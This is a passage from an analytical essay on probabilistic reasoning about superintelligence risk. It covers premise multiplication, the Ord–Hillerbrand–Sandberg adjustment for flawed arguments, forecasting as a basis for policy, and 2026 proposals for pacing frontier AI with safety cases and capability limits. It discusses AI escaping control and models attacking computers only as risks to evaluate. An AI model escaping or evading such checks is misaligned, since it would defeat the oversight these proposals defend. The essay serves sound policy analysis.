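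One way to handle doubt is to assign a probability to each premise and multiply them. The remedy claim has five premises: feasibility, timing, benevolence, effectiveness and net benefit. Someone who gives each an 80% chance of being true should give all five together a 33% chance (0.8^5). At 50% each, the result is 3%. A case whose premises each look strong can therefore still be more likely false than true.

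This simple multiplication is correct only if the premises are independent. In general, each probability has to assume that the earlier premises are true:

P(1 and 2 and 3) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2)

The correction can raise the result. If two premises each have a 50% chance but are always true or false together, the chance of both is 50%, not 25%. It can also lower it. Suppose there is a 60% chance that superintelligence arrives early enough to help, and that developers in a hurry make a benevolent one only 30% of the time, compared with 80% if it arrives late. The overall chance of benevolence is then

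0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 50%

If the machine is early, its chance of being benevolent is 30%, so the chance that it is both early and benevolent is 0.6 × 0.3, or 18%. Multiplying 60% by 50% would wrongly give 30%. The lower figure should worry defenders of the remedy claim, because they often want superintelligence soon.

A defender can also reply that a conclusion may be true for several reasons. If two independent arguments each have a 33% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.67², or about 55%. A superintelligence might reduce existential risk by designing vaccines, helping governments avoid war, or stopping dangerous rivals. But all of these require it to be benevolent, so adding more of them cannot raise the chance that at least one works above the chance that it is benevolent.

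The number of premises is partly a matter of taste. A critic who splits the same case into ten steps at 80% each gets 11% instead of 33%. Splitting a step is fair only if the critic gives each part a higher probability than the whole. People can misuse multiplication in the same way against warnings about AI, which also depend on several steps.

In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an entry in a contest run by the charitable foundation Future Fund, Alex Bates used conditional probabilities to estimate a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from an AI that escapes control. Bates warned that averages like this mislead when the inputs are uncertain by factors of ten or a hundred. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the true risk is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 50%. The average is about 5%, but the risk isn't close to 5% in either case. Someone who has to choose today should still use the average, but finding out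 which case is real before choosing would be very valuable.

The product also doesn't show what happens if the claim is false. If we consider only feasibility and benevolence, a 40% chance that superintelligence is feasible and a 90% chance that it is benevolent if people build it give a 36% chance of a benevolent superintelligence and a 4% chance of one with bad aims. If the two numbers are swapped, the chance of a benevolent one is still 36%, but the chance of one with bad aims is 54%. Trying to build an infeasible machine wastes money but does little other harm, whereas a superintelligence with bad aims could end humanity.

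### Allowing for a flawed argument

A list of premises may leave something out, and the reasoning that connects them may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, suggest a way to allow for this. When an expert calculates the probability of an event, the result is really the probability of the event if the expert's argument is sound. Let X be the event and A the soundness of the argument. Then

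P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose an argument gives a 90% chance that building superintelligence would lower existential risk overall. A reader thinks the argument has a 50% chance of being sound, and that if it is flawed, there is only a 5% chance that building would lower the risk anyway. The reader's own estimate should be

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.475

This doubt reduces the 90% by almost half. It matters even more for claims that something is nearly impossible, the main concern of Ord and colleagues. Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose also that the report has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong, the chance of a catastrophe is one in a thousand. The overall chance is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

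In many fields, serious mistakes happen more often than one time in a thousand. Hospitals get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. Ord and colleagues separate errors of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin made an error of theory when he put the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody knew about radioactive heat. Ord and colleagues cite the Castle Bravo nuclear test as an error of model, because its yield was far above the designers' estimate. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 through an error of calculation, because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

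Their main example of a safety argument concerns a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York. Some people feared that it might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the Earth into more of itself. Physicists calculated a risk below two in a billion for each year of operation, in a calculation with about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of an error, the chance of an error somewhere would be 0.3%, which is more than a million times the risk they reported. The collider had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that the argument relied too heavily on the Earth's survival as evidence of safety.

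Very small probability estimates can therefore give false comfort. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) discusses how courts should treat such estimates, and reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^-40 in a talk at an Oxford conference. Nobody can be that sure of an argument, so almost all the remaining risk comes from the chance that the argument is wrong.

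Having several independent arguments reduces this doubt. The safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider, which Mangano co-wrote, gave three arguments against the fear that the machine would create a dangerous black hole. Several physical theories imply that such black holes would evaporate quickly. If they didn't evaporate, they probably could not lose their electric charge, and charged ones produced by particles from space would already have done visible damage. If they did lose their charge, any that could swallow the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense old stars, which still exist. If each argument had an independent one in a hundred chance of being wrong, all three would be wrong only one time in a million. Nobody has three independent arguments of this quality that a superintelligence would be benevolent.

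Using the formula still requires guessing. In the earlier example, raising the 5% to 30% would raise the answer from 47.5% to 60%, and it is hard to say what would happen if an argument about superintelligence were wrong in some unknown way. The formula is still useful because it keeps people from treating a calculated result as their final estimate. For example, anyone who uses the break-even model of transition risk should ask how likely it is that the model omits something important.

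### Probabilities as a basis for policy

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore such estimates. In their 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they identify only three ways a forecaster could persuade a sceptic. An insurer can point to past cases, such as accidents among similar drivers, but nothing in the past resembles extinction caused by AI. An astronomer can combine physics with records of small asteroid impacts to estimate how often large ones happen, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI and its governance. The third way is personal judgment, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

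These judgments differ widely. In the 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risk, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The median superforecaster said 0.38%. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

A good record on other questions does not show whose estimate to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1%, and so exaggerates a one in a million risk ten-thousandfold. The two differ on only about one question in a hundred, and on those the penalty for saying 1% is tiny. It would take roughly a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of telling them apart with the logarithmic scoring rule, which uses the logarithm of the probability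 given to what happened. It would take about a trillion with the Brier score, which uses squared errors. The opposite mistake is easy to detect, since someone who gives zero probability to an event that happens gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score. Forecasters who are unsure therefore have a reason to report the higher end of their range.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue, on grounds of legitimacy, that a democratic government should be able to explain its reasons and should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They fear that a guess that the risk is 1%, multiplied by billions of lives, could justify almost any restriction, much as the infinite reward in Pascal's wager outweighs every other consideration. They want governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and to reject limits on AI development,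 which they think are likely to increase existential risk.

A reader replied below the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can know that limits on AI would probably raise it. That forecast also has no past cases, theory or record behind it. The reader added that good policies should also help if the risk turns out to be high. The reply is strong because it uses only the essay's own standard.

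Defenders of forecasting also answer that governments act on estimates whether or not they write them down. An official who calls a risk "negligible" has made a forecast too vague for anyone to check. Numbers also make disagreements easier to investigate. Suppose one person puts the risk at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. If an AI shut down a national power grid, the first would raise their estimate to one in a thousand, while the second would hardly change theirs because they already expect such an attack. The two have then found an event that would help to settle their dispute.

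A second reader pointed out that forecasts are even harder to use because they may already include the effect of precautions. The chance that an asteroid destroys humanity is lower if people will deflect it, but that is no reason to cancel the deflection programme. Astronomers can calculate the risk as if nobody would intervene. AI risk has no such baseline, because companies already try to make their products do what users want. A 5% estimate may include the effect of a great deal of safety work or very little, and a government that does not know which can't tell how much its own policy would change the risk.

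Narayanan and Kapoor argue persuasively against basing policy on exact probabilities. A policy that is right if the probability is 10% and wrong if it is 1% has a poor foundation when nobody can tell which figure is correct. They are less persuasive when they treat the lack of a reliable figure as a reason to leave AI development alone. Their criticisms apply equally to the claim that superintelligence would rescue humanity from existential risks, since nobody has a record of superintelligences removing such dangers or a theory of how often they would.

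### Whether a warning and a remedy bear the same burden of proof

Doubt weakens an extreme warning as much as an extreme promise. Someone who gives Yudkowsky's argument for a 95% chance of annihilation an even chance of being sound, and thinks there is a 5% chance of annihilation if it isn't, should settle on

0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 50%

With the same doubts, the claimed 90% chance that superintelligence would lower existential risk fell to 47.5%. A 50% chance of annihilation is an overwhelming reason not to build something, but a similar chance that building it would help is a poor reason to go ahead.

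A precaution such as a smoke alarm can be worthwhile even if the danger is unlikely. If a danger has a 5% chance of causing a $1,000 loss, a $10 precaution that halves that chance saves $25 on average, or $15 after its cost. Relying on a remedy is different because the remedy has to work. A patient who gives up a treatment that works 60% of the time needs a new drug that works more often. But if the patient can safely take both, the new drug may be worth trying even with a 5% chance of success.

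Research into how to make AI benevolent is like taking both treatments, as long as it doesn't speed up the dangers. It could be worth funding even if success is unlikely. Building a superintelligence to escape other risks is like giving up the old treatment, because people who do so accept the transition risk and may neglect vaccines and treaties while they wait. The claim that benevolent superintelligence would be a remedy therefore needs stronger evidence to justify building one than to justify research.

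Precautions can also impose heavy burdens, and then they need evidence too. Narayanan and Kapoor think anyone who wants to restrict freedom has to justify the risk estimate behind the restriction. But their principle also applies to AI companies, because a developer that builds a superintelligence exposes everyone on Earth, most of whom have had no say, to a danger based on beliefs that reasonable people reject.

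In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), Katja Grace, who led AI Impacts' study of sudden technological jumps, argues that the harm from regulating AI too much is minuscule beside the harm from regulating it too little. She also thinks people could easily restart AI development after stopping it. She compares those who fear a permanent stop to someone who is on fire and won't let anyone put it out, in case they can never get warm again. Bostrom's worry that a pause could become permanent is still a serious one, because if humanity needed superintelligence to survive or flourish, a permanent ban would itself be an existential catastrophe. But unlike extinction, a mistaken ban can be reversed if it hasn't become permanent.

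Ord and colleagues put the burden of proof on those who wanted to run the Large Hadron Collider, since leaving it off would avoid any danger from it. If society would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths among the 6.5 billion people then alive, the chance of destroying the Earth had to be below about one in 6.5 million. They thought the existing safety report, on its own, did not justify that much confidence.

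Nobody could offer a comparable assurance about superintelligence. Its defenders can fairly object that this standard is too strict, because the collider was built to gain knowledge, while a benevolent superintelligence would protect people from other dangers. On this view, a builder has to show only that the transition risk is lower than the risk superintelligence would remove. That requirement is much weaker than near-certain safety, but the builder still needs evidence to meet it.

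### Asking for evidence before each advance

People could decide about each more capable system as it comes, instead of deciding once whether to build superintelligence. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues examine three popular arguments against fears of extinction from AI. One, which they call Checkpoints for Intervention, is that people will have opportunities to step in before AI becomes too dangerous. Two proposals from November 2026 would create such opportunities by rule.

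In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower gains in AI capability so that work on preventing harm could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. Amodei argues that the risk depends on how people build and govern AI, and that the right choices can make it very small. He opposes a pause because he thinks it would be infeasible, would give up great benefits and could let authoritarian states get ahead.

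Amodei proposes laws that would require companies to assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outside groups would test the models, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly an employee's access. The government could block training or use that posed an unacceptable risk. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.

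In the other proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would change over time, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman argue that even if an AI were perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). They say they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

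Proposals of this kind have an advantage when nobody can measure the overall risk. An evaluator can test whether this year's model attacks real computers when its instructions are unclear, instead of asking whether superintelligence will be benevolent. But if each of ten advances carries a 1% risk of an existential catastrophe, the total risk is 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%, even though each step looked acceptable. A sensible limit on risk therefore has to cover the whole series.

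The quality of the evidence is a bigger difficulty. A safety case is a structured argument that a system will not cause serious harm. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026), Alek Westover objects that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing safety case for a dangerously capable model. Reviewers would have to rely on disputed judgments while companies pressed them to approve, and dangerous work might continue with official approval. Westover also compares waiting for a dangerous model before slowing down to braking only near the edge of a cliff. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is may find that the brakes work more slowly than expected.

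The formula for flawed arguments shows how much this matters. Suppose a safety case puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1%, but there is a 5% chance that the case is flawed and a 20% chance of catastrophe if it is. The total risk is then

0.001 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = about 1.1%

which is eleven times the stated figure. A second, independent safety case that was equally reliable would bring the total down to about 0.15%. Evaluators from outside the company could help to provide one, provided that they did not simply rerun the company's tests and share its assumptions.

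Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that the risks can become very small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making them very small would take many years of slower progress. America's lead over China is much shorter, so Lifland expects that it would also take an international agreement. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, modelled the waiting period of 60 to 90 days and found that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. The model has wide uncertainty, so this is better evidence that the delay would be short than of its exact length. The group supports the waiting period but wants a longer one. It would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate with China, then resume slowly if the talks failed.

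Others doubt that the people who build AI should set its pace. In September, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. In a summary of the article, Karpf adds that bank inspectors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. Amodei's November proposal partly addresses this point because it would give the government power to block models, but only Congress can grant that power. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposal met a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

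OpenAI's version depends on a measure of how far AI has surpassed people. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Jakub Pachocki had suggested perplexity a week earlier. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. A model that always gives the correct next word a 25% chance has a perplexity of 4. Perplexity is easy to calculate but does not measure a system's aims, so the safeguards would need separate evidence. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, dismisses the proposal in a commentary of the same name (2026) as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is harsh, but a limit that can always move constrains nobody unless someone other than the developer decides when it moves.

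A firm limit would also restrict what superintelligence could do as a remedy. A system only somewhat more capable than the best virologists might be enough to design a better vaccine, and it could fit within the limit. But preventing every hostile government or rival machine from causing a catastrophe might take a system far beyond human understanding. Altman and Brockman would not allow developers to build that system, even if its aims were perfectly good, until people could show they would keep control of it.
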